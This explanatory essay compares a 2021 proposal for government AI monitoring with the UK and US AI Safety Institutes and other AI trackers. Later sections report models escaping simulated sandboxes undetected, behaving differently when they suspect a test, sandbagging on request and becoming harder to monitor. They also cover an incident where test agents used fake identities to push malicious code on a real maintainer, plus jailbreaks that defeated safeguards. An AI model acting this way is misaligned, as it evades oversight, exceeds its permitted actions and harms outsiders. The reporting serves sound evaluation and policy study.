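# Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal for government monitoring of AI, compared with the AI Safety Institutes

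## The 2021 proposal and where it came from

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) is an early, detailed proposal for public bodies to regularly collect information on what AI systems can do, who uses them and with what effects. Two years later, the UK and the US each set up an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests the most capable AI models. Companies, universities and non-profit groups now measure AI as well. These bodies partly resemble the proposal but also differ from it, above all in how much they can learn about the internal work of AI companies.

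Jess Whittlestone was then a senior research associate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jack Clark had been policy director at OpenAI and had recently co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. Clark also helped run the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of data on AI research and investment. Much of the proposal amounts to moving that kind of work into government, where it would have steadier funding and better access to national data.

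Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments lacked good information about AI. Companies were putting AI systems on mostly unregulated markets faster than legislators could respond, and governments learned about those systems late and in pieces, often through ad hoc meetings with experts. Governments could have drawn on the papers, datasets and scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) that AI researchers constantly publish, but they lacked the staff and the routine to put this material together. VentureBeat, covering the paper the week it came out, described the state of regulation: a draft EU law, registers of city algorithms in Amsterdam and Helsinki, Chinese draft rules for recommendation algorithms, and US bills that had stalled in Congress.

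### Measuring once, and measuring again

Whittlestone and Clark used "measurement" broadly to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how accurately a system transcribes speech. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time to detect changes that can inform policy. For example, a single audit of a product for bias is a measurement, and it becomes monitoring if the audit is repeated every few months and the results go to an office that can act on them.

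Whittlestone and Clark's main example was face recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The audit covered only those three products at one point in time. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency, published a test of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others.

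As a next step, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to routinely test the systems on sale, using existing datasets to avoid collecting more pictures of people's faces. Vendors keep retraining their products on new data, so a system that passes a bias test in January may behave differently by June. A rule that caps bias therefore does little unless someone keeps testing the systems.

### What governments would measure, and why

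Under the plan, governments would monitor two things, the first being AI systems already in use. They would test these systems for harms and fund new tests where no good ones existed. Whittlestone and Clark suggested, for instance, using recordings of regional accents to find out which speakers a speech recognition product serves badly. They conceded that such tests capture only part of a system's effect on society, and that understanding the rest would require research on how people and institutions use the system.

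The proposal also called for monitoring new capabilities and the inputs that produce them: computing power, data, talent and money. Officials could learn a good deal from published research, by counting papers to see which fields attract attention and tracking benchmark scores to see which are advancing. They could also compare scores across benchmarks. ImageNet is a standard test of whether software can label photographs, and researchers have built harder versions, one with naturally confusing pictures and one with cartoons and sculptures of the same objects. If scores rise on the original but lag on the harder versions, the technology is becoming more capable faster than it is becoming reliable, which is useful to know before, for example, a police force buys it. Whittlestone and Clark argued that if governments had monitored computer vision this way, they could have anticipated commercial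 face recognition and investigated its biases sooner.

Robotics was a harder case because experiments are expensive and differences between laboratories make results difficult to compare. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. As Whittlestone and Clark understood it, the company dropped the contest because it was disappointed with the progress. They thought governments might take over designing such tests.

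Regulators could use the results of this monitoring to check whether products conform to the law, and to check again after each update. Governments could publish rankings of, for example, the fairest or most energy-efficient systems, modelled on the US Energy Star label for appliances. These would inform buyers and encourage companies to compete for the top places. Agreed measures would give impact assessments a common standard, where industry might otherwise end up assessing itself. Officials could also compare their country's AI research with that of other countries.

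Governments could also use monitoring to spend research money better. A field with fast progress and few papers may deserve more funding, while one with many papers and little progress may have run into an obstacle that calls for a targeted grant. Finally, monitoring could give officials early warning of powerful systems. Language models tend to be more capable when developers use more computing power to train them, so tracking where large amounts of computing power go would show which companies were likely to have such systems soon.

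Governments would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, while universities, contractors and grant recipients did part of the work. The scheme could range from some extra money for teams in existing agencies to a new department. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to control the core because outside projects can close when a think tank or company loses interest, and because whoever pays for a measure has some say in what it measures.

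### The limit on access

Whittlestone and Clark specified in a footnote that they were asking only for the access a standard customer gets, not for privileged access to company information. An official would test a product by buying it or using it through its public interface.

In 2021 it was reasonable to limit monitoring to what a government could do as a customer. Buolamwini and Gebru had embarrassed three companies with no more access than that, and a government needs neither a new law nor a company's consent to be a customer. But the limit ruled out pre-deployment access, the permission to examine a model before its release, which the later institutes came to rely on. Without it, a government would learn what a system could do no earlier than everyone else.

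Other passages are harder to reconcile with the footnote. Whittlestone and Clark expected some national security monitoring to draw on classified data, which only governments hold, and thought it could involve companies confidentially sharing information about emerging threats. Ordinary customers have access to neither. Perhaps the authors meant the footnote to cover product testing and treated security as a separate matter, though they did not make that distinction. The early-warning idea is also hard to fit within the footnote's limit, because a customer cannot see how much computing power went into training a model. The authors proposed to estimate it from research papers, which works only as long as companies publish the details.

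### The predictions and the feared failure

Whittlestone and Clark ended with three predictions of what would happen over the coming years if governments did not act:

- Private companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy technology whose costs fall on other people, and governments would have no tools to deal with it.
- The gap in knowledge between companies and governments would widen. Deployments would catch policymakers by surprise, and hurried, ill-informed laws would follow.
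- Somebody else would fill the gap. Most likely the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

Whittlestone and Clark gave no dates or thresholds for any of these predictions, so one can ask whether events went the way they expected but cannot score the predictions for accuracy.

Whittlestone and Clark also worried that governments might take their advice but carry it out badly. The "natural failure mode" was a measurement body that lacked the right connections inside government and produced information that wasn't useful for any particular decision. To avoid this, they proposed starting small and listed eight possible pilot projects, each meant to answer a policy question that an identifiable part of government already had. They wrote very little about how findings would get from the testers to a minister, and they put off detailed recommendations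 until they had talked to policymakers.

### Before and after the paper

The idea predates the 2021 paper. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Clark co-wrote, briefly recommended that governments "more systematically monitor the societal impact and diffusion of AI technologies" and measure how the technologies' capabilities progress. The 2021 plan proposed monitoring the same two things, though in 2019 OpenAI also wanted evidence to help laboratories decide what to publish.

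While still at OpenAI, Clark joined two other creators of the AI Index for an interview, Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI*. The interview followed a workshop whose main lesson was how hard it was to know what was going on. *Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023), a handbook chapter published that January, recommended that governments build infrastructure for monitoring AI publications. A few months later, Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* made a more concrete request, asking the US government for ambitious funding of NIST's work on AI measurement and standards.

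ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in May 2023 Whittlestone and Clark both co-wrote a paper about much larger dangers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) called for tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It distinguished a model's dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, from its propensity to use them. It cited the 2021 paper twice, once in its first recommendation to policymakers, which was to track dangerous capabilities systematically.

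The two papers are less similar than the citation makes them look. Whittlestone and Clark's leading example in 2021 was bias in products that anyone could buy, while Shevlane and colleagues' in 2023 was what an unreleased model might enable. Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend mainly on how AI interacts with society, because testing a model reveals less about those. They also wanted much more access to models. They noted that staff inside a company can examine a model more deeply than an outsider with an ordinary interface, and suggested that regulation could guarantee external testers a minimum testing period before release.

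Whittlestone had meanwhile moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. GovAI's profile *Jess Whittlestone* lists the post as Head of AI Policy. Two publications from mid-2023 show how far Whittlestone's position on access had shifted. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone started from the observation that companies were becoming more secretive. OpenAI had declined to disclose the computing power used for GPT-4, and the 2021 plan had depended on such figures.

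Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that leading laboratories voluntarily send the UK government confidential reports on each major new model, ideally beginning a month before training. A report would cover the tests the company had run and their results, the number and type of chips, and where the computers were located. Three people could run the pilot. The UK had just secured promises of early access to models from three companies, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought access alone would not be enough. Officials could not yet run some of the tests themselves, some facts cannot be learned from a model's behaviour, and access to a finished model comes too late to give much warning. They also saw a risk that companies might avoid looking for bad results because they would have to report them.

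*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which Whittlestone co-wrote with a large group, went further still. It covers disclosure rules, whistleblower protection, company audits and licences for the riskiest activities. It cites the 2021 paper in support of auditing companies against safety frameworks. This is a generous reading, because the 2021 paper proposed testing products as a customer.

Clark was moving the other way on regulation. In June 2024, Clark looked back on GPT-2 after five years in issue 375 of a personal newsletter, *Import AI*, and reported being increasingly at odds with proposals such as licences for AI development, because governments seldom give back powers once they have them. The part Clark still felt sure of was the 2019 sentence on monitoring. Clark listed later efforts to promote monitoring, including the 2021 paper, the push for NIST funding, and the international AI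 safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Clark wrote that good facts seemed to be a precondition for a sensible debate, though not a guarantee of one. Clark and Whittlestone thus both supported measurement, but by 2024 they did not seem to agree on what policies should follow from it.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 446*, made the case again, endorsing an essay by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The argument is that measuring a property of a system makes it visible to others, who can then work out how to "wire that measurement into governance", as happened with carbon dioxide readings in climate policy and testing for COVID-19. The list of missing tools had changed since 2021 and now included better accounting of computing power, cheap ways to evaluate AI agents, and audit methods that protect a company's secrets, though testing a product as a customer doesn't require such methods.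 Clark also mentioned having built measurement teams at Anthropic. This is an example of a company paying for the measurement of AI, which the third prediction warned about.

Gasser et al. (2026) are less hopeful. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, they argue that the people who measure AI work under the same competitive pressures as the people who build it, and that developers learn what the evaluators look for. Models then do well on tests without becoming safer or more reliable in use. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw the first problem, which was one reason they wanted governments to do the core of the work. The second is harder for their proposal to deal with, because their rankings were meant to make companies compete for a score. Shevlane and colleagues had already compared this danger to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and suggested that evaluators keep some tests private. Private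 tests stop developers from training on the answers, but they help less against a model that can tell when it is being tested and behaves well because of it, a possibility Shevlane and colleagues also raised.

### Did the paper influence the institutes?

No document has come to light showing that the 2021 paper influenced the creation of either institute, but there are some personal links. Whittlestone and Clark thanked Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, for comments and discussion, and then went on his podcast to talk about the paper. Clifford therefore knew the argument well when, in 2023, he was one of two people leading the UK's preparations for the Bletchley Park summit, around which the government launched its institute. Jade Leung and Paul Christiano, two co-authors of the 2023 paper on extreme risks, later took senior technical posts at the UK and US institutes. That paper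 cites the proposal, but the citation does not show that either of them acted on it.

The official account of the UK's AI Safety Institute starts with ChatGPT rather than the 2021 proposal. In the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the minister called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". DSIT's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Whittlestone and Clark had also warned of policymakers being taken by surprise, but the shared word is weak evidence of their influence, since it would have occurred to almost anyone after ChatGPT.

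The order of events also does little to support the case for influence. The UK announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, before the paper on extreme risks or the information-sharing proposal appeared, and Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described the UK institute as a more permanent form of that taskforce. Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* traces the US institute to an executive order on AI. NIST already had a record in testing AI and was an obvious home for the institute, even without Anthropic's lobbying.

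Whittlestone and Clark may still have influenced governments through conversation, since they had planned to spend a good deal of time talking to policymakers, and such conversations are rarely cited. The safer reading is that they described a need early and governments recognized it independently after ChatGPT was released.

Both institutes have changed their names since:

- 26 October 2023: the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announces the UK's AI Safety Institute. The government publishes its founding paper on 2 November.
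- November 2023: the US government announces the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST.
- February 2025, by the dating of Longterm Wiki: the UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute, which is now part of the Cabinet Office.
- June 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name IFP, a US think tank, was still using in August 2026.
- Autumn 2026: the US centre changes its name again, to CAISSI.

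## How government institutes test AI models

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. In early 2024 the UK institute (AISI) reported that this testing had begun and listed misuse and effects on society among its subjects. The institutes started with access to models before release, which Whittlestone and Clark had not asked for.

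### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. AISI explained in October 2024 that in its first year it had chosen to test models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. AISI lists two joint evaluations published that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

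The developer supplies a version of the model, which may be one that customers never see. It can be an early snapshot, and the filters that normally block dangerous requests may be off. Testers then examine several kinds of ability, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*:

- Cyber: the model looks for flaws in code, tries to recover a hidden piece of data, or tries to break into a simulated network.
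- Chemistry and biology: the model answers open-ended questions and writes laboratory protocols. For comparison, AISI gave the questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.
- Autonomy: the model works alone on software tasks, and on simplified versions of AI research and of copying itself to other computers.
- Safeguards: specialists look for "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse.

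*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a summary by the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reports that in the evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, publicly available jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases. With access to biology software, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Such findings are useful to the developer, and the UK government says AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards.

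The public learns much less. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, written after the institute was renamed in 2025, counted only two models with published performance tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 systems. It has since published more results on named models, including an evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

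Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In one test, the model tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitoring program watched the model's actions but could not read its written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier.

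AISI's 45% figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about one run in six. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI published these results on 2 December, about three weeks after Anthropic's report on the model. Early testing let AISI and Anthropic learn about the model sooner than outsiders, who had to wait until after its release.

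### What early access adds and what it costs

Early access gives a developer time to fix a fault before anyone can exploit it. It also lets testers remove the safeguards. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a customer cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. With the safeguards off, testers can measure the skill directly. This matters because AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a determined attacker may eventually be able to use the abilities they block. A state body can also use secret intelligence to design tests for national security risks, an advantage the 2021 paper anticipated.

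This kind of testing requires the developer's consent, which an ordinary customer does not need. US testing also depends on consent. The US centre arranged voluntary evaluations in 2026, and Cybersecurity Dive called them a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had earlier scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome. It was unclear what standards the centre would apply.

Customer-level access is enough for some of this work. For example, any customer could have used the public jailbreaks that defeated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. But it is a poor substitute for deeper access when testers want to learn what a model could do without its safeguards, or what it will be able to do next month.

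### Two years of results

AISI's first public overview of its tests appeared in December 2025. UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents it as a way to cut through hype and misinformation. AISI combined results on leading models released between 2022 and October 2025, normally running each task ten times per model. The main changes were large:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
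|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | just over 10% success (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | under 5% success (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Length of cyber task that models can complete alone | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% success (2023) | 60% (2025) |

The task lengths in the table are the times a human expert would need. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level cyber task, one that usually requires more than ten years of experience.

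In one study, AISI tested how much a frontier model helped people without a scientific background write a protocol for recovering a virus. Some participants used the model and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model. This measures real-world risk more directly than a quiz score does, but it doesn't show that the participants could carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

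Safeguards had also improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours. This reported 40-fold improvement is between two models released six months apart, so it does not describe the whole industry. Protection still varied between companies.

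The charts plot the best score so far, so their lines never fall. They show how far the frontier has moved, but they would not show that a new model did worse than its predecessor. AISI also chose not to compare particular models or developers. A hospital or police force choosing between two products therefore cannot use the overview the way Whittlestone and Clark hoped buyers would use public rankings.

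The figures quickly became outdated. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than the eight months it had estimated the previous December. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. In the tests published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. AISI estimated that the hardest of these would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

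### How dated scores become a lag

AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models is a good example of measurement turning into monitoring. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's computers. If a dangerous ability appears first in closed models, defenders have until open models catch up to prepare. Once open models have it, nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

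In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measures an open-weight model's lag by finding a leading closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. On a set of 70 short cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so the lag is four months.

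The institute ran a second comparison on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here the open models did worse:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, similar score | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5, similar progress | just under 7 months |
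| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, similar score | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | simulated attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got further | at least 7 months |

AISI estimated from such pairs that the lag was 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had put it at 6 to 10 months, so the lag seems to have shortened. To keep its measure constant, AISI used only the 70 short tasks, out of the 96 now in its full set, that allowed comparison with older results.

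The narrowing is plausible but not firmly established. The two ranges overlap, the 2026 figure is based on only two open models, and AISI has not published the scores behind the 2025 figure. The upper end of the newer range also fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which still trailed a closed model seven months older on the simulated attack. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

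In July 2026 CAISI, as the US centre was then called, assessed the same model, GLM-5.2, and judged its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months on a broader set of tests, which roughly agrees with the UK figure for cyber.

The lag is the time open models took to reach abilities that closed models had in late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and the institute warned that the lag it had measured does not predict how soon open models will match them.

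This work is closer to the 2021 plan than anything else the institutes do. They repeat the measurement, use it to estimate how long defenders have, and can test open-weight models without the developers' permission.

### NIST's public test

Whittlestone and Clark admired NIST's public testing of face recognition. In July 2026, NIST announced a similar program for AI models, called the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST will provide exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

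So far, the new scheme resembles the 2021 plan in that a public agency sets the test and holds the data. It will closely follow the face recognition test only if NIST tests a large part of the market, publishes results by product, repeats the tests after updates, and measures harms such as bias as well as performance.

Other US testing has become less public. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 the following month, as well as a joint study with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Both studies placed the Chinese model behind the leading US ones.

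### Models that suspect a test

A test is most informative when the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching.

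A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour as a result. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which counts only cases where signs of test awareness inside the model appear connected to a choice it makes. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), the share by that measure was 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. cheema objected that Anthropic had given almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how much to discount a good test result.

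Models that suspect they are being tested are a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill, because the suspicion may be why a model behaves well. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the network was real. Skill scores could still mislead if models deliberately underperformed. In 2025 AISI found that some models could do this when told to, but it had no evidence of models doing it unprompted.

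AISI has therefore begun to track how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable, which it calls monitorability (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the features that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

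### Agents that acted against real people

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests went wrong. The institute was comparing two simulated networks and had seven models attack them, in a total of 122 runs. The models had open internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped the evaluation within about an hour.

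AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

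AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models and had not revisited that decision soon enough.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It then tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI was ready to resume most evaluations by 1 October, about two months after the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

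A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to believe that its whole environment is simulated.

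The incident exposed a risk of privileged access. Removing a model's filters makes a test more informative but also more dangerous. There was no reason for the 2021 paper to cover this risk, because an official auditing a face recognition product as a customer faced no comparable danger.

### The dispute over access

Weeks after the incident, on 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the request was standing policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

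The British government could still test the released models as a customer, but it had lost the chance to examine them early. The dispute showed that a developer's consent may not be enough if its own government objects. Under a voluntary agreement, the UK has no legal means of insisting.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction and that US developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, said that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented. Early access seems to have resumed, since the results AISI published in December included tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

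## Who tracks AI's use, harms and effects on jobs

The AI Safety Institutes mostly test new models, but much of the 2021 plan was about AI that people already use. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) records who was tracking such use before the safety institutes existed. It was published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body funded by a charity, the Nuffield Foundation. The report took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from Whittlestone and Clark, and described seven regular efforts to monitor AI. Venture capitalists ran two of them, non-profits ran two, and a university and a forecasting company ran one each. The European Commission's AI Watch was the only one run by a public body.

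### The eight pilot projects

The table gives the closest match in 2026 to each of the eight pilots Whittlestone and Clark proposed. It includes Epoch AI, a non-profit research group with a public database of large AI models and the computing power used to train them. It also includes the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which compiles its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* by automatically searching the news.

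| Pilot project | Closest match in 2026 | Public or private | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whom AI datasets leave out | Occasional academic audits, no clear owner | Mostly universities | Irregular |
| Compare countries' strength in AI | Stanford's AI Index | University | Yearly |
| Hold competitions to measure progress | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Public | Announced July 2026 |
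| Fund better ways to assess AI | AISI, through grants and bounties | Public | Irregular |
| Track AI's use in particular work tasks | Anthropic's Economic Index; AISI's study of agent tools | Company; public | Every few months; one study |
| Record harms nationally | AI Incident Database; OECD monitor | Non-profit; intergovernmental | As reports arrive; daily |
| Measure adoption by sector | Statistics offices in the UK and US | Public | Several times a year or more |
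| Track who controls talent, computing power and data | Epoch AI | Non-profit | Continuous |

Some of these efforts match the proposal only loosely. Whittlestone and Clark wanted better assessment methods partly to speed up commercial progress, for example in computer vision, whereas AISI's 2024 bounty was for tests of dangerous capabilities. Neither record of harms is national. Epoch AI covers computing power much better than talent. The dataset pilot, meant to address bias, seems to have been the least successful.

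### A government count of agent tools

AISI's main work on AI use is a study of AI agents, language models that can act through other software. An agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that reads a calendar or sends a payment. Developers bundle tools into small programs called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Many developers publish their servers openly, so Stein (2026) could count the tools for the study, *How are AI agents used?*, without asking any company for data.

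Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, started with 73,338 possible servers, most of them from the code-sharing site GitHub. Stein removed duplicates, servers that no user had starred and entries that weren't servers, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. Stein then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it or act on the outside world, and to classify each server by whether it gave access to one specific service or to an open environment such as the web.

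Stein used O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, to categorize the kind of work a tool supports. As a rough measure of the stakes, Stein used O\*NET's survey of how much workers' decisions affect other people and their employer. To check the model's sorting, people with advanced degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing its answers. They agreed with it 81% of the time on what a tool does, 78% on the kind of work and 72% on whether the environment was open.

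Stein estimated use from monthly downloads at two public software registries, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers. The main trends were:

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Share of downloads that are tools for acting | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
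| Servers that can carry out payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Share of new servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Most tools that take actions supported medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Stein identifies finance as an exception because it has more tools in high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicts. But that pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so the growth in payment servers is better evidence that finance needs monitoring.

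The registries record when somebody installs a server, but not whether an agent ever calls it. They also miss copies that companies store internally and servers that run remotely. Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so the 65% partly reflects how developers bundle their tools. The sample is also skewed towards programmers. On Smithery, a registry that counts actual uses, IT tools made up 80% of use.

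The country figures are the least reliable. They come from one registry whose users are mainly Western, and the paper puts the US share at about half in one place and 57% in another. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the study, also puts the start of the rise in tools for acting at 24% instead of 27%, but this difference is small compared with the rise.

A more serious problem is that counting tools doesn't show what agents use general-purpose ones for. A tool that controls a web browser, for example, can book a hotel, move money or download malware. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, so the method is becoming less informative about what agents do. Stein acknowledges this and adds that the method will stop working if agents start building their own tools as needed.

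For now, AISI's tracking of public servers that connect AI to other software can give early notice of new uses. For example, someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same connection into their chatbots. AISI did the work with the Bank of England, which wants to know whether AI agents are starting to make payments. The project is close to what Whittlestone and Clark meant by a pilot, because it measures public data repeatedly to help answer a question from a part of government.

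Elliot Jones, who wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's report and cited Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper in it, later worked with Stein on the tool monitor. This link is more direct than any known between the paper and the founding of the institutes, though it doesn't prove that the paper influenced the monitor.

### Counting harms from the news

The AI Incident Database, which Whittlestone and Clark named as a model, relies on volunteers. Members of the public submit news reports of harm involving AI, editors accept or reject them, and several reports of one event become a single entry.

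The OECD uses an automated system to track harm from AI in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event an "incident" if AI contributed to actual harm, a "hazard" if it plausibly could contribute to harm, or unrelated. The models also check the label against the individual articles, write a summary and merge similar events. In one passage the OECD says the system finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another it says 30.

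By early December 2026 the monitor held about 19,660 entries, but counting them all as harms would overstate the number it recorded. Those dated 5 December include, as hazards, a warning about AI from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. On 4 December the software entered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice. It also classed an attempted romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped the victim from losing any money.

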